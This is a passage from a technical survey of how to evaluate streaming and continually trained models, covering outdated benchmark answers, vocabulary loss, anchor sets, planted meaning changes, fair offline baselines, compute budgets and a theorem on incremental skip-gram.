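A categorisation test uses words that people have sorted into categories such as animals. The evaluator groups the words' vectors into clusters and computes purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If one cluster contains four animals and a tool, and another contains three tools and two animals, the purity is 7/10.

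Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez compared three types of model. Incremental CBOW predicts a word from its neighbours, incremental skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word, and the word-context matrix counts which words occur together and compresses the counts. They tried 27 settings of each type, varying the length of the vectors, the number of neighbours and one further number, and scored every setting on two similarity tests (MEN and MTurk) and one categorisation test (AP). That makes 243 configurations. The stream was ten million English tweets from November 2009 to February 2010. With $p=320{,}000$, it allows 31 evaluations. (The caption of their results figure gives $p$ as 3,200,000, which would allow only three. The figure shows 31, so the caption probably has a zero too many.)

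These are the best settings of each type, with every score averaged over the evaluations:

| Model | MEN (correlation) | MTurk (correlation) | AP (purity) | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental CBOW | .488 | .439 | .294 | .407 |
| Incremental skip-gram | .440 | .400 | .321 | .387 |
| Word-context matrix | .440 | .343 | .319 | .367 |

### Correct vectors that lose points

The human ratings stay the same throughout the stream. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez concede that the procedure therefore can't adequately measure how well vectors adapt to change. A vector can even score worse because it correctly reflects a word's new meaning.

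For example, Shoemark, Liza and colleagues (2019), in *Room to Glo*, found that "vine" took on a new sense on Twitter in January 2013, when the video service Vine launched. Suppose a small test contains five pairs, rated before the launch. The ratings and ranks are invented:

| Word pair | Human rating | Rank by rating | Rank by old vectors | Rank by updated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vine, grape | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
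| river, boat | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| book, lamp | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| cup, cloud | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| vine, video | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The old vectors have a correlation of 1. For the updated vectors, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is $1-156/120=-0.3$. The model scores lower because it has learned how people now use the word.

A real test has many more pairs, and most of their words keep their meaning, so one changed word matters far less. The tweets in the RiverText experiment also cover only about four months, too short a time for many test words to have changed meaning. The scores in the table are therefore reasonable evidence of how well the vectors capture stable meanings, but they show almost nothing about how well the vectors adapt to new ones.

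Over longer periods, outdated answers can affect a large part of a test. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular tests of language models' factual knowledge, and compared the stored answers with current ones found on the web. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions disagreed with the current ones. For example, one stored answer names China as the most populous country, but India now has more people.

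The highest figure, from BoolQ, is hard to accept as it stands because the questions are yes-or-no, and even random answers would disagree only about half the time. The search was also imperfect, with about 90% of retrieved answers correct in a manual check. But the figures for the other four tests still range from 24% to 37%.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the current answer and the test counted it as wrong. With $\hat y_i$ for the model's answer, $y_i$ for the stored one and $y_i^*$ for the current one, this share of the $n$ time-sensitive questions is

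$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i\big]$$

The rate ranged from 8% to 24% across eight models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more, but their figures don't fit this well. A small Llama model from September 2024 had a lower rate than a Llama model from July 2023 on all five tests. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rates on four of the five tests, at 17% to 24%, possibly because it knew more current facts.

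Outdated answers in a test set can reverse a ranking of models. If 30 of 100 stored answers are out of date, a model that gives all the stored answers scores 100, while one that gives all the current answers scores 70.

### Words that leave the vocabulary

RiverText uses the Misra-Gries algorithm to limit its vocabulary, to a million words in these experiments. The algorithm keeps a counter for each word in the vocabulary. When a new word arrives and no counter is free, the algorithm lowers all the counters by one and drops the words that reach zero. A word can therefore be in the vocabulary at one evaluation and missing at the next.

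Once the model has dropped a word, periodic evaluation replaces the word's old vector with the average of all the vectors in the vocabulary whenever the word occurs in the test. A pair with one missing word is then scored by how close the other word is to the average, which has little to do with how similar the two words are. If both words are missing, they get the same vector and a cosine of 1, so they rank as the most similar pair in the test even if they have nothing in common.

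Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez warn that this substitution can affect the results, but they don't report how often it happened. The vocabulary could hold a million words, so the common words in the tests probably stayed in it most of the time. A smaller limit or a test with more rare words would make the problem worse.

The remedy is to report coverage, the share of test pairs for which the vocabulary contains both words, at every evaluation. The evaluator should also compare models on the pairs that all of them cover. Suppose model E covers 95% of the pairs and has a correlation of .45 on them, while model F covers only the 60% with the most frequent words and has a correlation of .52. Model F looks better. But if model E has a correlation of .54 on the pairs that both cover, it is better on the frequent words and also has vectors for the rarer ones. (These numbers are invented.)

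### One average for different measures

The overall mean in the RiverText results combines correlations and purities, which have different scales. Random vectors have a correlation of about 0, but a random clustering has a purity well above 0 because every cluster has a most common category. An evaluator can find the chance level of purity by shuffling the words among the clusters many times and computing the purity each time. The evaluator can then rescale both measures so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1, or report them separately.

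Reporting the scores separately shows that incremental CBOW has the lowest purity of the three methods, although it has the best overall mean. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez say they used a Borda count, a voting method that adds up ranks, but the steps they list average the scores instead. Adding up the ranks across the table's three rows puts CBOW barely ahead, with 5 against 5.5 for skip-gram and 7.5 for the matrix, where lower is better.

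They also chose the best of 27 settings for each model type using the same tests whose scores they report. The highest of 27 noisy scores is usually too high. If all 27 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of .01, the best one would score about .02 above its true value. Because each model type had the same number of settings, the bias may be similar for all three and matter less for comparing them than for the scores themselves.

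To avoid biased scores, one can choose settings on one test and report results on the others. For example, choosing among the three CBOW settings in the published ranking by MEN alone would select one with 300-dimensional vectors, which scored .508 on MEN. That setting scored .416 on MTurk and .289 on AP, compared with .439 and .294 for the overall winner. On a stream, one can also choose settings on an early stretch and report results on the rest. Li and colleagues did this in *TiC-LM*, tuning only on the first 10 monthly steps.

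### Test sets with dates

A dated test set contains questions and answers from a known period, so the evaluator can match the test to the data the model should know. Many sources already record the dates. *TiC-LM* sorts Stack Exchange questions by the date the asker accepted an answer, and software documentation by release.

The LongEval shared task updates its test sets for search engines with monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy et al., 2025, *LongEval at CLEF 2025*). Each snapshot has its own documents and user queries, and a statistical model estimates from users' clicks which documents were relevant. Participants trained their systems on the snapshots from June 2022 to February 2023 and ran them unchanged on those from March to August 2023.

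Clicks are easy to collect and always current, but users can click only on what the search engine displays. For this reason, one team in the scientific search task re-ranked the engine's own top results, which probably included the relevant documents.

*TiC-LM* and *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) both train models on monthly web crawls. In the crawls used by the second, 60–70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, so a crawl's date is a poor guide to the age of its contents. Li and colleagues found that a model's performance on a given month of Wikipedia could peak years after it had trained on that month's crawl. The date when someone wrote or confirmed an answer is more reliable. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* uses questions drawn from daily news, which have such dates, and splits them at each model's training cutoff.

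Undated tests can miss differences that dated tests detect. Li and colleagues trained one model on each month's new web pages alone and another on an equal mix of all the months so far. The two models averaged 49.6 and 49.4 on 22 ordinary language tasks, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.3). On old web pages, the first model's log-perplexity was .082 above that of a reference model trained on all the months, while the second's was .001 above it, so the first had forgotten far more.

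A dated test of word vectors needs new human judgments. *Short-Term Meaning Shift* (2018) collected them for 100 words from an online forum for Liverpool football fans. Forum members saw about five examples of each word from each of two periods and said whether its meaning had changed. Each word's score, from 0 to 1, was the share who said yes. The researchers suspected that 34 of the words had changed meaning. Another 33 had only become more frequent, and 33 had stayed equally frequent, so the researchers could check whether raters were reacting to frequency.

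The same method would work for similarity ratings if raters saw tweets from the current period before judging each pair. But with 500 pairs and ten raters per pair, collecting new ratings at all 31 evaluations would take 155,000 judgments. An evaluator could collect them less often, or only for some of the words. Choosing those words at random would be better than choosing the ones whose vectors had moved most in the model being evaluated, which would leave out changes the model had failed to capture.

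### An anchor set beside a fresh one

An anchor set is a fixed group of test items whose answers people have confirmed are still correct. At every checkpoint, the evaluator tests the model on the anchor set and on a fresh set of current items, and reports the two scores separately. A falling anchor score suggests the model is forgetting. If the anchor score stays steady while the fresh score falls, the model may be failing to keep up with the changing data, or the fresh items may have become harder.

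Choi (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, used this design for language models that learn new facts. Each month for two years, the models trained on up to 200 facts that had changed in Wikidata, an online database. The anchor was a set of facts that had not changed and that the models never trained on during the updates. One method, consolidation, retrained on the whole history only every six months and made small updates in between. The other, replay, retrained on the whole history every month, in one version with a small number of adjustable weights and in another with a large number. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the 24 months:

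| Method | Changed facts so far | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation every six months | 88.5 | 64.6 |
| Monthly replay, few adjustable weights | 84.6 | 73.9 |
| Monthly replay, many adjustable weights | 97.9 | 68.2 |

Consolidation did better than the smaller replay model on the changed facts but 9 points worse on the anchor, which tests facts it was not meant to change. The larger replay model did best on the changed facts but also did worse than the smaller one on the anchor. When Choi asked about each changed fact in wording absent from training, the smaller replay model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 74.1%. A fresh test set that repeats the training sentences can therefore overstate what a model has learned.

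An anchor set shrinks over time. The LongEval collection from 2022 has three periods, and *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) could use only the 124 queries that occurred in all of them, out of roughly 750 to 900 per period. Queries that people repeat every month are probably not typical, so the anchor's score shouldn't stand in for performance on all queries. To maintain an anchor set, an evaluator can do the following in each period:

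1. Ask people to label a random part of the set again, without showing them the old answers.
2. Remove the items whose answers have changed, and record how many there were.
3. Recompute the earlier checkpoints' scores on the remaining items, so that the whole curve uses the same test.

### Planted changes of meaning

In real text, nobody knows exactly when a word changed its meaning or by how much, so an evaluator can introduce known changes into the training stream instead. Bravo-Marquez, Khanchandani and Pfahringer (2022), in *Incremental Word Vectors for Time-Evolving Sentiment Lexicon Induction*, did this for a system that learns whether words are positive or negative. They swapped the contexts of randomly chosen test words with those of words of the opposite sentiment, then checked whether the system picked up the new sentiment. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez plan to extend the idea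 to the tests in RiverText.

Shoemark and colleagues planted several kinds of change in tweets. They drew 66 random subsets from a sample of a single month's tweets to serve as 66 months with no real change in meaning, then inserted made-up words. They gave a made-up word a new sense by substituting it for "pudding" at a constant rate and for "neon" at a rising rate. Suppose each real word occurs 1,000 times a month, and the made-up word replaces half the occurrences of "pudding" throughout and a share of "neon" that rises from zero to half. The made-up word starts with 500 uses, all meaning "pudding", and ends with 1,000, half of which mean "neon".

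The evaluator can then track the cosine between the streaming model's vectors for the made-up word and each of the two real words. To measure how slowly the model adapts, the evaluator can train a reference model on the final mixture alone and count how many tweets it takes for the streaming model's cosines to come close to the reference's.

A test set for detecting changes in word meaning needs controls as much as it needs real changes. Shoemark and colleagues inserted 90 words with a lasting change of meaning and 120 controls whose meaning only seemed to change. Some controls just became more frequent. Others had a sense that spiked once or returned every year, as "turkey" does around Thanksgiving, and the rest had many senses that came and went. A system that reports a change for these controls is reacting to frequency or to temporary shifts in use.

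Tests on the planted words also showed a problem with continuous training. When Shoemark and colleagues trained vectors through all 66 months and compared each word's first and last vectors directly, the average precision of their 50 top-ranked candidates was .00. Rotating the two sets of vectors to align them raised it to .27, and comparing each word's nearest neighbours instead gave .30. The whole space moves during training, so a large movement in a word's vector is poor evidence that its meaning has changed.

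Other designs stay closer to real language. *Time-Out* (2019) keeps all of a real word's uses and adds contexts from a second word. Its control words become just as frequent but gain no new contexts. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) replaces 46 target words at different rates, so an evaluator can check whether larger planted changes get higher change scores.

Failing to follow a word whose meaning changes from pudding to neon is a clear sign of trouble, but a model that passes these tests may still miss real changes. *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data* (2020) points out that most earlier studies merged words with unrelated meanings, whereas a real new sense is usually close to the old one and harder to detect. It is therefore best to include some pairs of related words.

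### Separating model change from test change

When both the model and the test have changed, the difference between two scores mixes the two changes. The evaluator can separate them with a cross-test, which scores the old and the new model on both the old and the new test. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 70 |
| New model | 78 | 76 |

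Someone who only ever scores the current model on the current test sees 80 and then 76, and concludes that the model has got worse. But the old model would have scored only 70 on the new test. On current data, the new model is 6 points better:

$$76-80=\underbrace{(76-70)}_{\text{change of model}}+\underbrace{(70-80)}_{\text{change of test}}=6-10=-4$$

The new model's score on the old test gives another way to split the 4-point drop. The change of model then accounts for $78-80=-2$ points and the change of test for $76-78=-2$. Both splits are correct. The new model is 6 points better on current data and 2 points worse on old data, so it has adapted but also forgotten a little. The evaluator should report both differences, or choose the one that matches the claim.

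The example also shows why it is risky to join scores from two tests into one long curve by adding a constant. The new test is 2 points harder than the old one for the new model but 10 points harder for the old model, so no single constant works for both.

The cross-test requires saved copies of the old model and the old test and, as in the accuracy matrix, a single rule for fitting any readouts. With 1,000 items in the new test, treating the two scores as independent gives the 6-point difference a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing the models item by item usually gives a smaller standard error.

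Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, measured the effect of the test alone. They ran five search systems, without changing them, on successive versions of three collections. The systems' scores rose and fell anyway, and their ranking changed too. Keller and colleagues therefore also compare each system with a pivot, a fixed system that takes every version of the test. Their pivot was BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. With $S$ for the system's score and $P$ for the pivot's, they compute the relative improvement on the old and the new test and subtract:

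$$\Delta RI=\frac{S_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{old}}}-\frac{S_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{new}}}$$

A negative $\Delta RI$ means that the system's lead over the pivot has grown. In the invented example, with the old model as the pivot, the new model's relative improvement is −2.5% on the old test and 8.6% on the new one, so $\Delta RI$ is about −11 percentage points.

Comparing a system with a pivot can change the conclusion. In one late round of a collection of COVID-19 papers, the raw score of ColBERT, a neural ranking system, was slightly higher than at the start, but its lead over the pivot, BM25, had shrunk. Keller and colleagues leave open how best to choose the pivot, which also matters. A frozen neural model goes out of date, which makes every newer model look better over time. A keyword formula like BM25 has no learned weights to go out of date, but it may score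 higher on some new tests than others because, for example, users' queries match the wording of the documents more closely. If storage allows, an evaluator can use both.

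## Building an offline model for a fair comparison

Keller and colleagues used a fixed pivot, but most papers on streaming training compare the model with one trained offline on the same corpus. The offline model usually also has shuffled data, several passes, more varied batches, preprocessing based on the whole corpus, a learning-rate schedule that fits the length of training, and settings chosen using all the data. When it is compared with any streaming checkpoint except the last, it has also trained on data that the streaming model had not yet received. If the offline model scores five points higher, nobody can tell which of these advantages produced the difference.

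The claim being tested determines which of the offline model's advantages the evaluator should remove. To measure how much the order of the data reduces performance, the evaluator should keep everything except the order the same for both models. To advise a team choosing between streaming and periodic retraining, the evaluator should let the offline model keep every advantage the team could give it in practice and remove only those that require knowledge of the future.

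Few published offline models differ from the sequentially trained model in only one way. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the planning software of self-driving cars, compares sequential training on seven groups of data with training on all seven shuffled together. The optimiser, peak learning rate and effective batch size are the same, but the schedule and the number of updates differ. The paper therefore calls its shuffled runs "neither order-only controls nor upper bounds".

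### Removing the advantages one at a time

Shuffling gives every stretch of training the same mixture of data, so the model doesn't forget January's data while it learns December's. To measure how much this helps, the evaluator can run the streaming recipe on a shuffled copy of the stream, with the same model, batch size, learning rate and number of updates. Martinović and colleagues came close to this in their video experiments, where they trained the offline reference on the same frames and for the same number of updates as the streaming model.

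Repeated passes give the offline model more updates than the streaming model. The evaluator can limit the offline model to one pass, or let the streaming model reuse stored examples until both have processed the same number, counting repeats. The two may still have seen different numbers of distinct examples, which also matters. When Martinović and colleagues gave their larger network two passes over the 12-hour London video instead of one, its score on the Cityscapes street scenes rose from 69.0 to 70.3. A single pass over 25 hours of video, about the same amount of training, gave 72.5.

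Batches differ in variety as well as size. At the 3.75 frames per second of those experiments, 512 consecutive frames cover 136 seconds of one walk, while 512 shuffled frames come from all over the video. To test whether variety within batches mattered, Martinović and colleagues shuffled ImageNet once and read it in that order through a window that moved eight images at a time. Successive batches overlapped almost completely, as they did with the video, but the images within a batch were unrelated, with an average similarity of .004, against .665 for the video. Because training on this stream worked about as well as ordinary offline training, they blame the near-duplicates within each video batch for the streaming model's deficit. The experiment can't measure the effect of drift, because there is no drift in a shuffled ImageNet.

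Training on varied data at the same time may help even if the streaming model forgets nothing. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* tests this with an ensemble made of copies of the encoder, one saved after each part of the data. After training, the researchers join the vectors from all the copies and fit one linear probe to them. The joined vectors are longer than a single model's, so where appropriate the researchers keep only as many directions as a single model's vectors have dimensions.

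Their simplest experiment used handwritten digits. The network first learned to tell odd from even on clean images, then small digits from large ones on noisy images. The final test was telling odd from even on noisy images. The ensemble did better than a network trained on one task after the other, but a network trained on both tasks together did better still, probably because only joint training had to find features that served both labels and worked in noise. Joint training also beat the ensemble when the researchers cut ordinary image datasets into four random chunks, so its advantage doesn't require drift.

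These references split the gap between streaming and offline training into three parts. The "incremental joint" model is a single model that, after each chunk, continues training on all the data so far.

| Difference in probe accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ensemble minus sequential model | Forgetting |
| Incremental joint model minus ensemble | The benefit of training on the data together |
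| Offline model minus incremental joint model | The ability to learn that a network loses through repeated training |

Preprocessing can also leak information from later data into earlier inputs. Suppose a sensor's average reading is 20 for the first half of the year and 30 for the second. An offline pipeline that subtracts the yearly mean of 25 uses readings from the second half to prepare January's inputs. Vocabularies and data filters can leak information in the same way. For their monthly web crawls, Li and colleagues removed duplicate pages only within each month. They also dropped a standard quality filter because its classifier had been trained on pages from all the months. If the comparison is only meant to test the effect of data order, it is simpler to give the streaming model the offline vocabulary and statistics as well.

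A learning-rate schedule often depends on a known end. A common choice is the cosine schedule, in which the learning rate at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

A cosine schedule depends on the total training length $T$, which a stream doesn't have. Saving checkpoints from one long offline run is a poor way to get reference models for earlier dates, because the learning rate is still half its maximum midway through the run. A checkpoint from that point will usually be worse than a model whose training was planned to stop there. The evaluator can instead train both models with a schedule that needs no end date. Martinović and colleagues held the rate constant after a warm-up in their streaming runs. Li and colleagues tried restarting the cosine schedule every month, and also tried lowering the rate slowly throughout, with a short cooldown before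 each evaluation.

### Choosing settings without looking ahead

Many researchers choose a training method's settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of replay, by running each candidate over the entire stream and keeping the one with the best final score. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) points out that this breaks the rule that the learner sees the data once, so a real system may not be able to reproduce the results. *Continual Learning* (2020) calls this error the bias of the future, and recommends using only past and present data to choose settings.

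The usual remedy is to split the stream. Researchers choose settings using an early part, which the learner may go through any number of times. The learner then makes a single pass over the rest, and only that pass counts toward the score. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) reserved the first 5% of CLOC, about two million geotagged photographs, for choosing settings.

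*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compared several ways of choosing hyperparameters, including full runs over the stream, and found that tuning on the first task alone did about as well as the others on commonly used benchmarks. This may partly reflect the benchmarks, since the first task is a good guide to the rest when all the tasks are similar in size and difficulty.

It is a worse guide when the speed of drift changes. Suppose a model tracks one number that takes a random step of variance $q$ before each example, and each example measures the number with noise of variance 1. The model moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each measurement. Its mean squared error when it predicts the next value is

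$$\frac{\eta^2+q}{\eta(2-\eta)}$$

If $q=0.0001$ during the tuning period, the best $\eta$ is about 0.01, which gives an error of 0.010. If the steps later become ten times larger ($q=0.01$), the same setting gives an error of 0.51, while $\eta=0.1$ would give 0.105. The streaming method's error is then nearly five times what it could have been, because the evaluator tuned it while the data was changing slowly.

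In *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (2024), the learner chooses its hyperparameters on the first few tasks in the usual way, then adjusts them on later tasks, starting each search from the previous best values. This uses no future data, but the evaluator has to count the computation for every search.

The offline model needs to be tuned as carefully as the streaming method. If the streaming method gets 50 tuning trials on early data and the offline model gets one standard recipe, part of the difference in their results comes from tuning effort. An offline model that represents retraining in June can use all data up to June for tuning, since a team retraining then would have it. The latest weeks of that data are a sensible validation set because they most resemble the data to come.

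### Retraining on each prefix

Suppose an evaluator plots the streaming model's accuracy each month and draws a horizontal line for a model trained offline on the whole year. If the evaluator tests both models on February's articles at the end of January, the offline model has already trained on articles about February's events and on later ones that describe how those events turned out.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such look-ahead in finance. They trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, and had them rate about 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. When the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each year's headlines, one standard deviation of the models' signal corresponded to a difference of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the next day's return.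 When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 33.0 basis points.

The 2024 model also scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general language tests (an average of 41.8 against 39.4), so a small part of the increase may not come from look-ahead. The size of the bias also varies, and one of the other model families that Yan and colleagues tested gained almost nothing. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that a model limited to text available at the time predicted returns about as well as leading unrestricted models, and concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that application. An evaluator can't know the size of the bias in advance, so it is safer to remove it.

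To remove it, the evaluator trains a separate offline model for each checkpoint, using only the data up to that moment, which is called a prefix of the stream. If the $K$ checkpoints are equally spaced and the cost of training is proportional to the amount of data, the total cost in units of one full run is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{k}{K}=\frac{K+1}{2}$$

Retraining at each of twelve monthly checkpoints takes as much compute as 6.5 full runs. Retraining at each of the 31 evaluations in the RiverText experiment would take as much as 16. This is practical for word vectors, but for a large encoder most teams will need a method that uses less compute.

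The fair comparison that takes the least compute is to compare the models only at the end of the stream, where both have seen the same data. This needs one offline run but gives only one point. Spacing the checkpoints unevenly gives several points for less than one extra full run. With prefixes of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the stream, the five runs take as much compute as 1.94 full runs, and adding shorter prefixes by further halving keeps the total below 2. However, this leaves no reference between the halfway point and the end.

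Another option is to retrain at a few dates and use the latest retrained model in between. Li and colleagues did this at seven cutoffs, roughly two years apart. Each retrained model got as many tokens (word pieces) as their smaller continual run had processed by that date, for a total of 1.16 trillion. By the same rule, retraining at all 114 months would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, or about 85 times as many as that continual run. This is more than the formula gives because the continual run used half its tokens on the first month, so even the earliest retrained model needs half as many tokens as the full run. Occasional retraining lets the reference go out of date. Just before the next cutoff it is nearly two years old, which makes the streaming model look better on current data. That is fair if the team really would retrain every two years, but it doesn't measure what offline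 training can do.

Yan and colleagues gave every model the same training budget of about 100 billion tokens, whatever its cutoff. Each model took about 2,000 GPU hours, so all twelve took roughly 24,000. This takes more compute than letting the budget grow with the prefix, but it keeps later models from doing better merely because they trained longer.

Starting each offline run from the weights of the previous one saves time, but it produces a weaker reference encoder and makes streaming look better than it is. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split a dataset randomly into halves, trained a network on one half, and then continued training it on all the data. That network did worse on test data than one trained on everything from scratch, even though the two halves came from the same distribution. The gap was smaller when the first round contained more of the data. Logistic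 regression suffered no significant damage, so starting from old weights is fairly safe for a linear readout. Experiments that measure this effect should also match the number of passes over the data, as *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) does by training one network on all the data in both rounds.

A team without enough compute for prefix retraining at full size can use smaller versions of both models to measure how the gap between streaming and offline training changes over the stream. It can then check whether the gap is similar at full size with a single full-size offline run at the end.

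### Equal updates, equal examples or equal time

Two models can receive the same number of updates but use different amounts of computation. In Ghunaim and colleagues' experiments, plain replay trains on 256 images per update, 128 new ones and 128 from storage. A method without replay processes half as many images in the same number of updates. Counting examples, including repeats, accounts for this difference but not for the extra computation that some methods do on each example, such as running an old copy of the model for comparison.

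Counting arithmetic operations is stricter. Garg and colleagues set a total budget of operations for the CLIP models in *TiC-CLIP* and divided it evenly among the time steps, though they exempted their offline reference and one continual method. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) fixes the number of updates per time step, and on one benchmark it allows 400 updates of 1,500 images at each of 20 steps. Dividing the budget evenly matters because a method that could save its whole budget for the last step could train offline.

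None of these budgets includes waiting. On a live stream, new data keep arriving while the model trains. Ghunaim and colleagues give the example of a social network with 350,000 posts per minute. A learner that needs ten minutes to train on one minute of posts falls behind by about 3.1 million posts in that time, and an old version of the model has to classify them all. Real-time evaluation builds this delay into the test. For a learner that costs $k$ times as much as the stream's speed allows:

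1. The stream delivers a batch, and the latest finished version of the model predicts its labels.
2. The evaluator scores the predictions.
3. If the learner is idle, it starts training on the batch. It then stays busy for $k$ steps and misses the next $k-1$ batches.

Ghunaim and colleagues assumed that plain replay exactly keeps up with the stream ($k=1$) and measured the cost of the other methods relative to it. The table gives the online accuracy on CLOC with 40,000 stored images:

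| Method | Relative cost $k$ | Share of batches used for training (%) | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, plain replay | 1 | 100 | 20.3 |
| ACE, replay with a modified loss | 1 | 100 | 19.4 |
| LwF, imitates the earlier model | 4/3 | 75 | 18.7 |
| RWalk, protects important weights | 2 | 50 | 16.1 |
| MIR, replays the examples most at risk | 5/2 | 40 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS, trains three copies to set the learning rate | 3 | 33 | 13.6 |
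| GSS, stores a diverse set of examples | 6 | 17 | 9.1 |

The slower methods mostly did worse. To find out whether this was only because they trained on less data, the researchers slowed plain replay down to match each method, so that it skipped the same batches and made extra updates on the rest. Plain replay still beat every method, although it led the compute-heavy ones by at most 3.5 points.

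They also ran the reverse test, on a stream slow enough for every method to use all the data. RWalk did better than plain replay there, but this result was misleading because plain replay was idle half the time. When plain replay used that time for extra updates, it did far better than RWalk. With the same correction, it beat MIR by 11 points and GSS by 17.

The scores are online accuracies, and Hammoud and colleagues' blind classifier scored 17% on this stream, higher than four of the seven methods. A model that updates often can exploit runs of identical labels better than one that is several batches behind, so part of the penalty for slow methods may come from these runs. Using near-future accuracy in step 2 would remove most of this effect.

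Offline models face the same time constraints as online models. Suppose a team retrains every 30 days and each run takes a week. The model's newest training data is seven days old at release and 37 days old when the next model replaces it. A test on data from the day after the cutoff would measure a model that nobody could have used on that day. In a real-time comparison, the evaluator should score each offline model only on the days when it would have been in service.

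### A case with a proof: incremental skip-gram

For skip-gram with negative sampling, which learns word vectors from pairs of nearby words, there is a theorem about how close the streaming and offline versions are. For each pair, training brings the two words' vectors closer together and pushes the first word's vector away from those of $k$ "negative" words drawn at random from a noise distribution. That distribution depends on word frequencies, so the standard version has to read the corpus once to count words before training. *Incremental Skip-gram Model with Negative Sampling* (Kaji and Kobayashi, 2017) removes this first pass by counting words as they arrive.

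Let $q_n(v)$ be the probability of drawing word $v$ according to counts from all $n$ words, and $q_i(v)$ the same probability from the first $i$ words. The batch version uses $q_n$ throughout, and the incremental version uses $q_i$ at position $i$. Everything else in the two objectives is identical, so for the same vectors $\theta$ they differ by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{2ck}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\big(q_i(v)-q_n(v)\big)\,\psi^-_{w_i,v}$$

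where $c$ is the number of neighbours on each side and $\psi^-_{w,v}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $w$ and $v$ not being neighbours. Early in the corpus, $q_i$ is a rough estimate. Later it settles down, and the early errors become a smaller share of the sum.

Kaji and Kobayashi prove that the expected difference is

$$C\cdot\frac{H_n-1}{n}\qquad\text{with}\qquad C=2ck\sum_{w,v}\rho_{w,v}\,\psi^-_{w,v}$$

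where $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ and $\rho_{w,v}$ is the covariance between the events that a given position holds $w$ and that it holds $v$. Since $H_n$ grows like $\log n$, the difference shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$. Going from a thousand words to ten million divides it by about 4,100. The expected square of the difference shrinks at the same rate. It follows that the best vectors for the incremental objective are, in the limit of infinite data, as good on the batch objective as the batch version's own best vectors.

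The result shows only that the best possible solutions score equally well, not that one pass of training finds them or that the two sets of vectors are the same. The proof also applies a bound for fixed vectors to the best vectors, which depend on the data. That step works if the vectors can't grow without limit. For the smoothed noise distribution used in practice, which draws rare words at a higher rate than they occur in the data, the argument relies on a first-order approximation.

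The most important assumption is that the words come from a stationary distribution, so that a word is equally likely at the beginning and the end of the corpus. The proofs also treat words at different positions as independent, although in real text they are not. The formula fitted very well when Kaji and Kobayashi checked it on up to ten million words, but they built each dataset by sampling sentences at random from a news corpus, which removes any drift.

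Under drift, the difference between the two objectives need not shrink as the stream grows. Suppose a new word is absent from the first half of a stream and makes up 0.2% of the second half. Without smoothing, it makes up 0.1% of the batch version's negative samples throughout. In the incremental version, it makes up none of the negative samples in the first half and about 0.06% on average in the second, or 0.03% overall. These shares don't depend on the stream's length. Drift also has a second effect that the theorem doesn't cover. Both objectives give old and new word pairs equal weight, but one pass of gradient descent over changing text tends to fit the vectors more closely to the latest pairs.

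More recent theory supports this. *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning* (2026) studies an online learner whose training targets include a correction that keeps it close to an offline model. The remaining gap between the two is at most proportional to the errors that an offline model trained on the past makes on each new batch. If the data can arrive in any order, this bound doesn't shrink to zero in general, however long the stream.

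Kaji and Kobayashi's experiments are also a good example of matching. They compared their incremental version with the word2vec program and with their own batch version, which adjusted the learning rate in the same way as the incremental one (with AdaGrad, which needs no end date). All three did equally well on five standard word tests. The vocabularies were similar in size, with about 220,000 words for the incremental version and 246,000 for word2vec. Limiting the incremental vocabulary to 100,000 or 150,000 words noticeably lowered scores on two tests, so a comparison with unequal vocabularies would have made a memory limit look like a weakness of streaming. After training on ten million sentences, adding another million took a tenth as long as retraining the batch version.

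### Why the offline model is not an upper bound

A streaming model may beat the offline model on a given period, although researchers often call the offline model an upper bound. The offline model has more information, but it minimises the average loss over all periods, and the model with the lowest average may not be the best for any one of them.

In the earlier article stream, the share of relevant articles falls from 90% to 10% after the first 1,000 of 2,000 articles. A model with a single estimate for the whole stream puts the share at 50% and needs 1 bit per label, compared with 0.47 bits for a model given only the current share.

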